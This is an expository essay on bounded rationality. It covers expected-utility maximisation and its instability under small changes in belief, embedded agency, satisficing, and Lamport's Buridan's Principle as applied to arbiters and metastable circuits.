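# Bounded rationality: expected-utility maximisation from current beliefs, and its limits for embedded agents

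## Beliefs, desires and action: what the dispute is about

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited time, information and computing power can choose well. The field developed in opposition to an older ideal, expected-utility maximisation. An agent that maximises expected utility scores each option by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are, and takes the option with the highest score. An awkward consequence is that an agent that follows this ideal at every moment can drop one course of action for another because of a tiny change in belief. Critics conclude that no real agent does or should choose this way, since every real agent is a physical part of its world with limited time to think. Defenders answer that what an agent should do now depends only on what it believes and wants now.

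### Credences, utilities and the formula

Decision theorists split a choice into acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the agent's options. A state is a way the world might be that the agent cannot control and that determines which outcome each act would produce. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who finds a mushroom and cannot tell whether it is a delicious paddy straw or a poisonous death cap. The agent has a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 (certainty that the state does not hold) and 1 (certainty that it does). The credences in all the states must add up to 1. Each outcome has a utility, which measures how much the agent wants it or wants to avoid it.

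| | Paddy straw (credence 0.8) | Death cap (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | satisfied: +1 | dead: −100 |
| Do not eat | hungry: −1 | hungry: −1 |

To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of its outcome in each state by the credence in that state, and adds up the products:

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + Cr(S₂) × U(O₂) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

Here A is the act, S₁ to Sₙ are the states, O₁ to Oₙ are the outcomes A would have in those states, Cr is credence and U is utility. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Not eating has a utility of −1 whatever the mushroom is. The maximiser therefore goes hungry, although it thinks the mushroom is probably safe. Eating would be the better act only if the maximiser's credence that the mushroom is a paddy straw were above 99/101 (about 0.98).

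"Expected" here means a probability-weighted average, just as the expected result of rolling a die is 3.5. The word is a little misleading, because nobody who eats the mushroom ends up with a utility of −19.2. Utility need not mean money or self-interest, and an agent can place a high utility on the welfare of strangers.

Some people would rather guard against the worst outcome than average over all the possible ones. Schwarz replies with an example in which 100 sheep will die without an antidote, and about one in a thousand treated sheep dies anyway. In the worst case every sheep dies, with or without treatment, so an owner who looked only at worst cases would save the price of the antidote and lose the flock. Averaging takes account of how unlikely that outcome is if the sheep are treated.

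### Three claims about maximisation

The sentence "rational agents maximise expected utility" can express a claim about the structure of preferences, about what an agent ought to do, or about what goes on inside the agent. Writers often fail to distinguish these claims, which need different kinds of support.

The claim about structure rests on a theorem from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of 1944. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* concerns prospects, which are lists of possible consequences with a probability for each. It imposes three conditions on a person's preferences:

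- Ordering: of any two prospects, she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if she ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, then she ranks P at least as high as R.
- Continuity: if she ranks P, Q and R in that order, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to her as Q.
- Independence: if she ranks P at least as high as Q, she still does so when each is only one branch of a gamble, with the same probability in both cases and the same prospect R on the other branch.

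If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function such that she ranks P at least as high as Q exactly when P's expected utility is at least as great as Q's. An observer can then describe her as a maximiser, but has no reason yet to think she consults the function. The theorem covers her preferences only at a single time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, preferences that differ over time are no evidence of irrationality, since people change their minds.

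The normative claim is that an agent ought to take the act with the highest expected utility by its own current credences and utilities, so what it ought to do depends on what it believes. Schwarz imagines ten miners trapped in one of two shafts as the water rises. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. For an agent with a credence of 1/2 in each shaft, the expected number of deaths is five if it blocks either shaft and one if it blocks neither. If each death counts equally, the agent should block neither, even though one of the other acts would certainly have turned out better. Schwarz treats whether the agent's beliefs and desires are reasonable as a separate question.

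A standard for judging decisions may be poor advice on how to make them. The Stanford entry draws a comparison with arithmetic, where Peano's axioms define correct addition but nobody would use them to teach a child to add.

The claim about process is that real agents choose by calculating expected utility. Economists don't need this claim. In 1953 Milton Friedman proposed treating people as if they maximised utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who says this concedes that people don't actually do so.

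Critics who appeal to instability are attacking the normative claim. They can accept the representation theorem, which does not cover change over time. Evidence that people never calculate would not prove these critics right, because we can still judge whether someone who did not calculate chose the best act. The critics instead cite limits on calculation as a reason to think that a standard no physical agent can meet is the wrong standard for physical agents.

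Their target is also more specific than the textbook principle. Schwarz states the principle for an agent faced with a decision problem, which leaves open how often a new problem arises. A moment-by-moment maximiser treats every moment as a new decision problem. At each time t, it takes an act A that maximises expected utility EUₜ(A), calculated from its current beliefs (credences Crₜ) and desires (utilities Uₜ), regardless of what it did or decided before.

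The past can still affect such an agent indirectly. A half-built house changes what is worth doing today, and so does a promise the agent wants to keep, but having decided yesterday to do something is not in itself a reason for the agent to do it. The agent can also pursue distant goals. A chess player who considers every move afresh may be aiming for a checkmate twenty moves away. The forum post *You Only Get One Shot* describes a related picture, in which "actor-moments" each get one action before they become part of history. The post presents this picture as an aid to thinking about agents inside their environments and does not propose a rule for choosing actions.

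### Agents inside their world

An agent that scores every act against every state is easiest to model as separate from the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic". Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game that takes button presses as input and produces pixels as output. Alexei can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Their other character, Emmy, is inside the world she is trying to change. An embedded agent like her has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it.

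The most direct problem for the formula is that the agent is smaller than its world. An agent larger than its world could hold an exact model of it and work out the consequences of every course of action. Emmy cannot, because a complete model of her world would include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is. Standard Bayesian reasoning, the usual account of how credences should respond to evidence, starts with a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, but Emmy cannot store even one of them in full detail.

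The classical theory also assumes that a person has worked out everything that follows from her beliefs, which she cannot do. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty in 1967, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

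Demski and Garrabrant admire AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised mathematical model of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and seeks reward in it, even though it is uncomputable. They object that embedded agents face problems of a different kind, which an approximation to AIXI would not solve. One of these problems comes from self-knowledge. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is certain it will take the ten. One common method defines the expected utility of taking the five as the utility the agent expects given that it takes the five. The agent assigns that condition a probability of zero, so the calculation requires dividing by zero.

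Thinking also takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the world can change in important ways while an agent is reasoning about what to do. By the time the agent has compared its options, some may no longer be available.

Philosophers disagree about whether such limits should alter the standard or only excuse agents who miss it. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak drew attention to how quickly the task of checking one's beliefs for consistency gets out of hand. With 140 logically independent beliefs the number of cases is about 1.4 × 10⁴², and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* puts the time that a very fast supercomputer would need at 20 billion years. (The entry describes the cases as pairs of beliefs, but the figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.)

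Some philosophers infer that full consistency is not a proper demand on human beings. Others compare the perfectly consistent reasoner to a frictionless model in physics, and say that people reason better the closer they come to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a weakness in this comparison, which is that physicists later add the friction back, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. Defenders and critics of maximisation disagree in much the same way.

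### Simon's complaint and satisficing

Herbert Simon had based a new account of choice on human limits well before this. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows a great deal about his surroundings, has stable and orderly preferences, and can compute which option ranks highest. To choose as that theory describes, a person must put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and attach probabilities to them if they are uncertain. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind. In his lecture for the Nobel prize in economics, he was still objecting that eminent economists, including Friedman, had placed the study of how people actually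 decide outside economics.

Simon's alternative requires much less of the chooser. A man selling a house must answer each offer before he sees the next. He settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and sells to the first buyer who meets it. If good offers come easily he raises the price, and if they are scarce he lowers it. Simon soon afterwards named this procedure "satisficing", which means searching through the options until one reaches a threshold, called the aspiration level. He thought that chess players do something similar when they look for a clearly winning position instead of the best move. Sixteen further moves from a middle-game position would allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but in a rough trial on two such positions he could cut the lines that a player had to examine to fewer than 100.

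An economist might say that the house seller is maximising once the value of waiting is counted, but to do so he would need the probabilities of the offers on every later day. In Simon's calculation, the best acceptance price on any day equals the price that the seller can expect if he does not sell that day and sets the best prices from then on. Suppose that the house is sure to fetch $12,000 on Friday, and that Thursday will bring one offer, of $10,000 or $16,000 with equal probability. On Thursday the seller should accept $16,000 but refuse $10,000. Wednesday's acceptance price is therefore $14,000, because a seller who waits has an equal chance of getting $16,000 on Thursday or $12,000 on Friday. Working backwards from the last day in this way is easy when the probabilities are known. Simon's seller does not know them, so he starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

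This objection is mainly about how people decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon's early writings kept expected utility as the normative standard and held that people satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize". His argument therefore leaves open whether a more intelligent agent ought to maximise at every moment. Satisficing does, however, produce different behaviour over time than maximising. A satisficer stops looking once it has found a good enough option, so a slight improvement in a rival option does not make it switch. A slight fall in the value of its own option can still take that option below the threshold and start a new search.

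Defenders of maximisation hold that the rational act is the one that is best given the agent's current beliefs and desires, and that steadiness has no value of its own. Some of their opponents keep the formula but take computation into account, so that an agent stops deliberating when the expected benefit of further thought is worth less than the computation it would use. Others penalise departures from a default policy, which is whatever the agent would do without further deliberation. Bratman and colleagues propose that the agent keep to its plans, so that it has fewer questions to reconsider. Another proposal limits how fast an agent's behaviour may change, however fast its beliefs change.

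## How a small change in belief can reverse a maximiser's action

The dispute over steadiness centres on an argument meant to show that the claim that agents ought to maximise at every moment has an unacceptable consequence. The argument has mathematical, empirical and normative premises.

1. An agent ought to be a moment-by-moment maximiser. (Normative. The critic assumes it in order to refute it.)
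2. In some choices, an arbitrarily small change in credence makes a completely different act the best one. (Mathematical.)
3. Real agents face choices of this kind, and their credences keep moving as evidence arrives. (Empirical.)
4. An embedded agent either cannot follow all the resulting reversals or does worse over time if it follows them. (Empirical.)
5. A standard of choice for embedded agents should not require what they cannot do, or what makes them do worse over time. (Normative.)

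Conclusion: moment-by-moment maximisation is the wrong standard for embedded agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of maximisation has to reject one of them. The mathematics is not in doubt, but the demand that a standard should fit the agent's abilities is more open to challenge. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz describes a shopper who forgets to buy soap. The shopper could have bought it, and doing so was better given the shopper's own beliefs and desires, so Schwarz counts the omission as a mistake, however ordinary forgetting is. By the same reasoning, an agent also makes a mistake if it fails to notice that the other of two projects now has the higher expected utility.

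### Two projects with even prospects

Suppose an agent can work on project A or project B. A yields 10 units of utility if some state s holds and 0 otherwise. B yields 10 if s does not hold and 0 otherwise. If p is the agent's credence in s, then EU(A) = 10p and EU(B) = 10(1 − p).

| Credence in s | EU(A) | EU(B) | Best act | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 6.0 | B | 6.0 |
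| 0.49 | 4.9 | 5.1 | B | 5.1 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | either | 5.0 |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.9 | A | 5.1 |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 4.0 | A | 6.0 |

A small rise in the agent's credence in s, from p = 0.49 to p = 0.51, switches it from putting everything into B to putting everything into A. The best act has an expected utility of 5.1 in both cases. Any change in credence that crosses 1/2 reverses the agent's choice, even one as small as a move from 0.4999 to 0.5001.

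One might expect the agent to hedge by dividing its effort. Let x be the share of effort that goes to A, and suppose that each project pays in proportion to the effort it gets: 10x if s holds and 10(1 − x) if s fails. Then

EU(x) = 10px + 10(1 − p)(1 − x) = 10(1 − p) + (20p − 10)x

For any given p this is a straight line in x. When p = 0.49 its slope is −0.2, so the best share for A is zero. When p = 0.51 the slope is +0.2, so the best share is the whole. The line is flat only at p = 1/2, where every division of effort is equally good. The agent can hedge, but hedging never gives a higher expected utility than the best all-or-nothing choice.

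### What Berge's theorem guarantees

A theorem that Claude Berge proved in 1959 explains why the best value changes continuously while the best act can jump. It applies to any choice among acts whose values depend on something that can vary, here the agent's beliefs, if three conditions hold. First, the value of an act must depend continuously on the act and the beliefs together. Second, the set of available acts must be non-empty and compact. For acts that correspond to numbers, compact means that the set is bounded and includes its limit points. Any finite list of acts is compact. Third, the set of available acts must not jump as beliefs change, which is guaranteed if the agent's options stay the same.

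Under these conditions, the highest attainable expected utility is a continuous function of the agent's beliefs. In the two-project example, it is the larger of 10p and 10(1 − p). It falls steadily from 10 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 1/2, then rises back to 10 at p = 1.

The theorem's result about the acts themselves is weaker. If beliefs converge to a limit and the best acts along the way converge to a particular act, that act is among the best at the limit. This property, called upper hemicontinuity, does not work in reverse, because an act can be among the best at the limit without being close to the best act for any neighbouring belief. For example, dividing effort evenly is a best act at p = 1/2, but for every other p, however close, the agent should put everything into one project. B is best for p just below 1/2 and A for p just above it, so by upper hemicontinuity both are best at 1/2. The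 example meets every condition of the theorem, yet the agent switches abruptly from B to A as p passes 1/2.

If there is exactly one best act for every belief, the best act is a continuous function of beliefs and the jump cannot occur. One way to ensure this is to give the agent a continuous range of acts, any two of which it can mix, and a strictly concave expected utility, so that a mixture of two different acts is always worth more than the corresponding average of their separate values. Diminishing returns have this effect. Suppose a project's payoff grows with the square root of the effort, so that an agent who gives A a share x of its effort gets 10√x if s holds and 10√(1 − x) if it fails. The best share for A is now p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is about 48% at p = 0.49 and 52% at p = 0.51.

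Even if the best action varies continuously with belief, a small change in belief can change the action a lot, because a continuous function can be very steep. If the payoff from a share x of effort is 10xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, the best division satisfies x/(1 − x) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1 − a)). As a approaches 1, payoffs become nearly proportional to effort, and the best division changes more steeply with p around p = 1/2.

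| Utility from a share x | Best share for A at p = 0.49 | Best share for A at p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0% | 100% |
| 10x^0.99 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 10x^0.9 | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| 10√x | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| logarithm of 10x | 49% | 51% |

With an exponent of 0.99, the agent's division of effort changes continuously with its beliefs, but a small change in belief still moves about 96% of its effort from one project to the other, which is hardly better for a critic who objects to sudden reversals.

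An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its payoff should divide its effort in proportion to its credences. This is a form of Kelly betting, which sizes bets so that the bettor's money grows as fast as possible in the long run. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) groups Kelly betting with several other techniques that tend to maximise an expected logarithm. An agent with logarithmic utility is still an expected-utility maximiser, but a small change in its credences changes its action only slightly. The instability therefore comes from combining maximisation with certain kinds of options and payoffs, and how much it matters depends on how often real choices are of those kinds.

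### When reversals are large or frequent

Many real options are discrete. A person can't accept 49% of a job, for example. Unless one option is best whatever the agent believes, an agent with a finite list of options must jump from one to another at some point as its beliefs change, because there has to be a boundary between the beliefs that favour one option and those that favour another. A longer list can make the jumps smaller. If the agent with square-root payoffs can divide its effort only in steps of 10%, it will move in steps of 10%. Where payoffs are proportional to effort, finer divisions don't help, because the agent still jumps from one extreme to the other. Increasing returns also push it to the extremes, because half the effort then produces less than half the payoff.

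Randomising can make an agent's policy, the rule that gives a probability for each act, less sensitive to small changes in belief, but it has drawbacks. Thompson sampling, another technique on Garrabrant's list, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. In the two-project example, the agent would pick A with probability 0.49 before the change in belief and 0.51 after it, so its policy would hardly change. But if it drew afresh each day, it would change projects on about half the days, far more often than a maximiser whose credence crossed 1/2 only now and then. Its expected utility would also be slightly lower, about 5.0 at p = 0.51 compared with 5.1 for an agent that chose A.

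A small change in belief that reverses an agent's choice between two plans changes more of its future actions when the plans share fewer steps. A student who cannot decide between surgery and psychiatry takes the same medical degree either way, so she can change her mind several times in the early years without doing anything differently. If she were torn between surgery and a career as a concert pianist, each change of mind would immediately change what she did. The expected utilities could be the same in both cases, because they measure how good each plan is, not how many steps the plans share.

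An agent reverses its choice often only if its credence stays near the threshold. By Bayes's rule, moving from 0.49 to 0.51 requires evidence only about 8% more likely if s holds than if it fails. Equally weak evidence against s returns the agent to 0.49 and to project B. An agent that starts at 0.9 is much less prone to reversal, since it needs evidence nine times as likely if s fails as if it holds before the two projects are even level. Weak and conflicting evidence can therefore keep an agent near 1/2 switching between projects. If the evidence is informative and s does not change, the credence will eventually move towards 0 or 1 and the reversals will stop. They may continue if the world keeps changing or the evidence never settles the question.

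Work already done also makes reversals less likely, even in an agent that gives no weight to its past decisions. Suppose each project takes ten days and each day's work reduces utility by 0.2. After five days on A, finishing it would reduce utility by 1, whereas doing B would reduce it by 2. Continuing has an expected utility of 10p − 1 and switching has 10(1 − p) − 2, so the agent should stay with A unless p falls below 0.45. After only one day on A, the threshold is 0.49, down from 0.5 at the start. Small fluctuations in belief are therefore most likely to reverse the agent's action at the start of a project, or in work where today's effort does not shorten tomorrow's. Larger changes in belief can still interrupt a project that is well under way.

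This weakens the empirical part of the argument but does not eliminate it. The critics need cases where very different courses of action are nearly tied, the agent's credences stay close to the point where its preference reverses, and it has made little progress on its current course. Such cases surely exist, but we cannot tell from the mathematics how common they are. Defenders of maximisation also stress that an agent can lose only a limited amount by failing to switch at a near-tie.

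### Small changes in desire, and agents made of parts

Berge's theorem is not specific to beliefs, and a small change in utilities can also reverse the agent's action. Suppose that A yields utility a if s holds and B yields utility b if it fails. If p is the agent's credence in s, A is the better project when pa > (1 − p)b, or equivalently p > b/(a + b). Suppose p stays at 0.49 and b stays at 10. If a is 10.4, A's expected utility is 5.096, and the agent chooses B, whose expected utility is 5.1. If a rises to 10.5, A's expected utility rises to 5.145 and the agent switches to A. An agent may therefore give up one project entirely because it has come to value the other slightly more, even if it has learned nothing new about either.

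Merging two agents can produce the same sensitivity. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in direct proportion to the amount, and they set up a joint agent to maximise a weighted average of their utilities. If Alice's weight is 0.51, she gets all the cake, and if it is 0.49, Bob does. At equal weights the joint agent is indifferent, so the smallest incentive on either side would decide who gets the cake. As before, diminishing returns would change the result. If each further slice were worth less to the person who ate it, the joint agent would divide the cake.

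The example is less damaging than it looks if Alice's utility really is proportional to her share of the cake, because she then has no reason beforehand to prefer half the cake to an even chance of all of it. But once the weights or a coin toss have decided who gets the cake, the loser has nothing to gain from keeping the agreement. Nash bargaining avoids this all-or-nothing result by maximising the product of the two parties' gains instead of a weighted average of their utilities. In its weighted form, it would give Alice 49% or 51% of the cake.

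A single agent may face a similar problem if its plans come from inner parts that compete for control. When the agent adopts whichever plan has the highest estimated value, each part has an incentive to overstate the value of its own plan. At p = 0.49, the part that favours A need only report 5.2 instead of the true 4.9 to get all of the agent's effort. One possible remedy is an auction in which the parts bid for the right to carry out their plans. The winner receives the reward its plan earns, so no part gains by bidding more than it expects to receive. However, the highest bidder still gets all of the agent's effort, so a small honest change in the bids can still reverse the agent's action.

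### Preferences at a moment and decisions over time

Writers on agency have tended to make parts of this argument alongside other objections to expected utility. MacIver (2022), in *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory*, objects that the theory equates an agent's preferences at an instant with its decisions over time. His main evidence is how the theory's supporters defend the requirement that preferences not be circular. They say that an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up where it began, but with less money. Such a series of losing trades is called a Dutch book.

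MacIver replies that a Dutch book exploits decisions, and can extract money indefinitely only from an agent that must always decide the same way. A real agent can learn to refuse the offers. Even if it doesn't, it may choose in circles for a while as it learns and then settle into a consistent order. His example is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. A standard algorithm for this problem has a well-defined utility function, yet it keeps reversing its choice of machine as it learns about the payouts.

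Desires can change with experience too. MacIver would probably accept a first durian to find out how much he values the fruit, and would probably then refuse a second. A gambler's choices may also change after each bet simply because his bankroll has changed.

These examples count against the theory's usual defence, but they only partly support the instability argument. When the bandit algorithm changes machines because it has learned something, the reversal is not a defect, and an agent that refused to reverse would learn or earn less. MacIver shows that changes of course are normal in a learning agent. A critic of maximisation must also show that some of those changes are out of proportion to what the agent has learned.

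Edward Fredkin's paradox is that the more alike two options are, the harder it is to choose between them, although the choice matters less. MacIver thinks the right response is not to care. He expects an actual agent to choose partly at random when its options are close, perhaps taking the better one 60% of the time, and to become more consistent as the gap widens. He also rejects a perfectly sharp threshold on physical grounds. But he accepts that people come to maximise something like a utility function in small, well-understood domains with strong incentives.

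The expected-utility formula is easiest to apply to a single choice from a fixed list. Over a long sequence of choices, an agent may revise the concepts in which it frames its beliefs and goals, so one revision can change both. It may also rely on habits it learned by trial and error, well before it has any belief about why they work. In such cases it can be unclear which credences and utilities to use in the formula. This problem is separate from whether the resulting act is stable under small changes in belief.

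An answer to the forum question *why the focus on expected utility maximisers* makes a different objection to acting on current beliefs. It argues that a reflectively stable agent, one that would not want to replace its own way of deciding, still cares about the possible worlds that its observations have ruled out. Such an agent is "updateless", meaning that it follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything.

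Reversals would not in general be prevented if the agent had to decide, before a report about s arrives, which project to pursue after each possible report. The expected utility of a policy is an average over the reports, and the agent maximises it by assigning to each report the project that is better given that report. It therefore still switches at p = 1/2. Deciding before the report and deciding after it lead to different choices when the value of what happens after one report depends on what would have happened after another, for example because the agent wants to be fair to people who gain in different cases.

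Critics who accept the conclusion may still disagree about what follows from it. A commenter on the forum post *We are confused about agency* describes expected-utility maximisation as a paradigm with enough "anomalies and limitations" to suggest that a much better one can be found. The post's author replies that maximisation works quite well for ideal agents, but sees no reason to expect an elegant unified theory of bounded ones, since different models might suit different aspects of agency. Another comment is that a comprehensive theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of unbounded agents as the bounds are relaxed. The author answers that a clean theory would have to look like this if one existed, but that this is no reason to think one does.

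## Why a physical agent cannot decide with perfect sharpness

In the two-project example, a maximiser works on A whenever its credence in s is above 1/2 and on B whenever it is below. No physical mechanism can follow that rule exactly and also be sure of choosing by a deadline. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) concludes that if a choice between separate options depends on an input with a continuous range of values, nothing can make that choice within a time limit that holds for every input. The title refers to the story of Buridan's ass, which starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

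### The ass between two bales

Let the bales stand at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and let f(x, t) be the position at time t of an ass that started at x. Lamport's proof runs as follows:

1. An ass that reaches a bale stays there, so f(0, t) = 0 and f(1, t) = 1 at every time t.
2. The ass obeys the laws of physics, and Lamport assumes that these make f(x, t) a continuous function of x.
3. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. At any time t, there is therefore a starting point from which the ass is exactly halfway between the bales.
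4. By continuity, an ass that starts close enough to that point is also still between the bales. The starting points that leave it without hay at time t therefore include a whole interval.

Since t can be arbitrarily long, some starting points leave the ass undecided until it starves. The proof does not depend on symmetry or on how the ass decides. If the ass prefers the left bale, or prefers it more strongly as it gets hungrier, the starting points from which it starves are closer to the right bale.

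The interval of indecision can be extremely narrow. Suppose the bales are one unit apart and the ass's distance from the midpoint grows by a factor of e (about 2.718) in every period of length τ. After time t, the ass is still between the bales only if it started within ½e^(−t/τ) of the midpoint. The interval is therefore e^(−t/τ) wide, which after ten periods is about 0.00005 of the distance between the bales. Lamport likewise argues that the lack of dead asses shows only that the chance of putting one in the wrong place is negligible.

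An agent choosing between projects could work similarly, with its credence p as the starting point. It would settle on A after about 3.9τ at p = 0.51 and after about 8.5τ at p = 0.5001, but it would never settle at exactly p = 1/2.

### Railway crossings and arbiters

Lamport's modern version of Buridan's ass is a driver at an unguarded railway crossing, who must either cross before the train comes or wait for it to pass. If she reaches the crossing early enough, she is on the far side of the track when the train arrives, and if she reaches it too late, she is still on the near side. Her position when the train arrives varies continuously with when she reaches the crossing, so for some of those times she is on the track. Lamport imagines her starting to cross, hesitating, and perhaps switching between the brake and the accelerator, although either crossing or waiting would have been safe.

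A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can avoid a crash by stopping in front of it until he has chosen a side, but then his decision has no time limit. A pilot who must fly past a balloon cannot stop, and Lamport proves that some starting positions lead to a collision even though the pilot can climb and dive as well as turn. A continuous range of options therefore does not always avoid the problem.

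Computer engineers encountered the principle as the arbiter problem. An arbiter is a circuit that must decide, for example, which of two signals came first. If the signals arrive almost together, the circuit can get stuck in an intermediate state called metastability, like a ball balanced on top of a ridge. In a machine that represents 0 by zero volts and 1 by five volts, a wire may then carry 2.5 volts, which some circuits read as 0 and others as 1. The arbiter must pick one signal for the rest of the computer to work correctly, though it often doesn't matter which.

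Engineers can tolerate metastability because it usually ends quickly. In *Metastability and Synchronizers*, Ginosar (2011) models a latch, a circuit that stores one bit, as two amplifiers that drive each other apart. The voltage difference between them grows as e^(t/τ), where τ is a time constant of the circuit. If the difference starts at V₀ and the latch settles at V₁, settling takes τ × ln(V₁/V₀), so starting ten times closer to perfect balance adds only about 2.3τ. The probability that a metastable latch has not settled after time t is e^(−t/τ).

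In one of Ginosar's examples, a latch becomes metastable two million times a second, but has 100 time constants to settle before another circuit reads it. It fails on average once in 4 × 10²⁹ years. At low voltage and high temperature, the time constant τ might be ten times longer, so a single clock cycle would allow only ten time constants. The table shows what happens if such a latch becomes metastable 200 times a second.

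| Time allowed | Probability of still being undecided | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10τ | 0.000045 | 2 minutes |
| 20τ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 28 days |
| 30τ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1,700 years |

Ginosar rounds these times to a minute, a month and 1,000 years. Waiting two more clock cycles turns a useless circuit into one that will probably never fail in its owner's lifetime, but no finite wait reduces the probability of failure to zero.

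### Noise, ties and discrete states

Noise does not get around the principle, though many people suggest it because random vibrations soon knock a ball off a knife edge. Lamport replies that noise can prevent someone from starving the ass on purpose but not by accident. If the ball lands at random, vibrations are as likely to keep it balanced as to make it fall. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017; first circulated in 1976) treats noise as one more unpredictable input. Noise changes which signals make the device hang, but the device can still hang.

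Engineering evidence supports this. Kinniment (2009), in *Synchronizers, Arbiters, GALS and Metastability*, cites a 1975 result that Gaussian noise does not change a circuit's probability of escaping from metastability. If the initial imbalances are evenly spread, they remain so after noise is added, so just as many fall close to the balance point. Noise does help against an adversary who always sends two signals at the same moment, because it keeps them from hitting the balance point exactly.

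Adding a rule for ties does not solve the problem. If the driver resolves to stop whenever she cannot tell whether it is safe to cross, she must still decide whether she can tell. In his notes on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport finds the same flaw in a 2008 proposal to settle very close elections by tossing a coin. If "very close" meant a margin of under 500 votes, the lawyers would argue about whether the margin was 499 or 501. Always waiting for the train does work, because it removes the decision, but the driver would then have to wait even if the train were an hour away.

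Lamport and Palais also answer an objection about devices with discrete stable states. A flip-flop, a basic memory circuit, always ends up at 0 or 1 if it settles at all, so the function from its initial state to its final state is discontinuous. Their proof needs continuity only in what the device does over any finite time. It has three parts:

- The device's output over time depends continuously on its input over time.
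- Any possible input can change gradually into any other.
- The outputs in which the device has decided by a given time r fall into separate groups, and no gradual change leads from one group to another without leaving these outputs.

The first two parts imply that a gradual change connects the outputs for any two inputs. There must therefore be some inputs for which the device has not decided by time r. For example, suppose an arbiter sends a positive pulse if signal a came first and a negative pulse if signal b did. As the signals get closer together in time, the positive pulse can come later and later until it never comes. Past that point, a negative pulse can appear, very late at first and then earlier. The flip-flop can behave this way even though it has stable states, because it can take arbitrarily long to reach one of them.

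### Digital hardware and rounding

Digital computers make vast numbers of discrete decisions on schedule without violating the principle because, as Lamport explains, the inputs to these decisions are normally discrete already. A stored bit has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer doesn't read it while it is changing. Kinniment similarly contrasts comparing integers, which is fast and takes a bounded time, with comparing real quantities such as arrival times, which takes longer the closer the quantities are.

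A program that stores its credence as a 64-bit number can therefore switch from B to A at exactly 1/2, and do so on time. But if the credence depends on a microphone or a camera, some circuit has to convert a continuous signal into digits, and this conversion is itself a discrete decision with the same difficulty. Rounding does not avoid the problem, because an agent that rounds a continuous reading to the nearest hundredth must still decide whether a value very close to 0.495 becomes 0.49 or 0.50.

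Leonard Marino proved that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect metastability. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) gives a version of his argument in which a bit can be 0, 1 or M, for metastable. If two inputs produce different outputs, and one input is turned into the other a bit at a time, with each changing bit passing through M, then the output must contain an M at some point. Designers can still stop one uncertain bit from making others uncertain, using circuits described in *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026), although in general such circuits are exponentially larger.

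### Is the world continuous?

The proof depends on the assumption of continuity, and Lamport discusses at length whether that assumption is true. If ordinary differential equations describe a system and meet certain reasonable conditions, known theorems guarantee that the system's later state depends continuously on its initial state. He knew of no equally general result for partial differential equations, which describe systems such as fluids and fields. But he observes that physicists have generally considered continuity a requirement for any meaningful theory.

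The "reasonable conditions" matter even in Newtonian physics. *The Dome* (Norton, 2008) describes a dome of a particular shape on which a mass at rest at the top can start to slide spontaneously. The equation of motion violates the usual smoothness condition, so the mass's initial state does not determine its later position. The dome still does not help an agent meet a deadline, because nothing determines when the mass will move.

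An arbiter based on quantum measurement can also fail to decide in a bounded time, even though measuring an electron's spin gives only "up" or "down". Lamport imagines an arbiter that uses a magnet to set an electron's spin and then deflects the electron towards one of two detectors. To get an answer in a bounded time, the experimenter must confine the electron to a bounded region at the start. By the uncertainty principle, its momentum then has no upper limit, so it has a small probability of flying between the detectors too fast for the magnet to deflect it far enough. Lamport admits that this analysis of one device is not a general proof.

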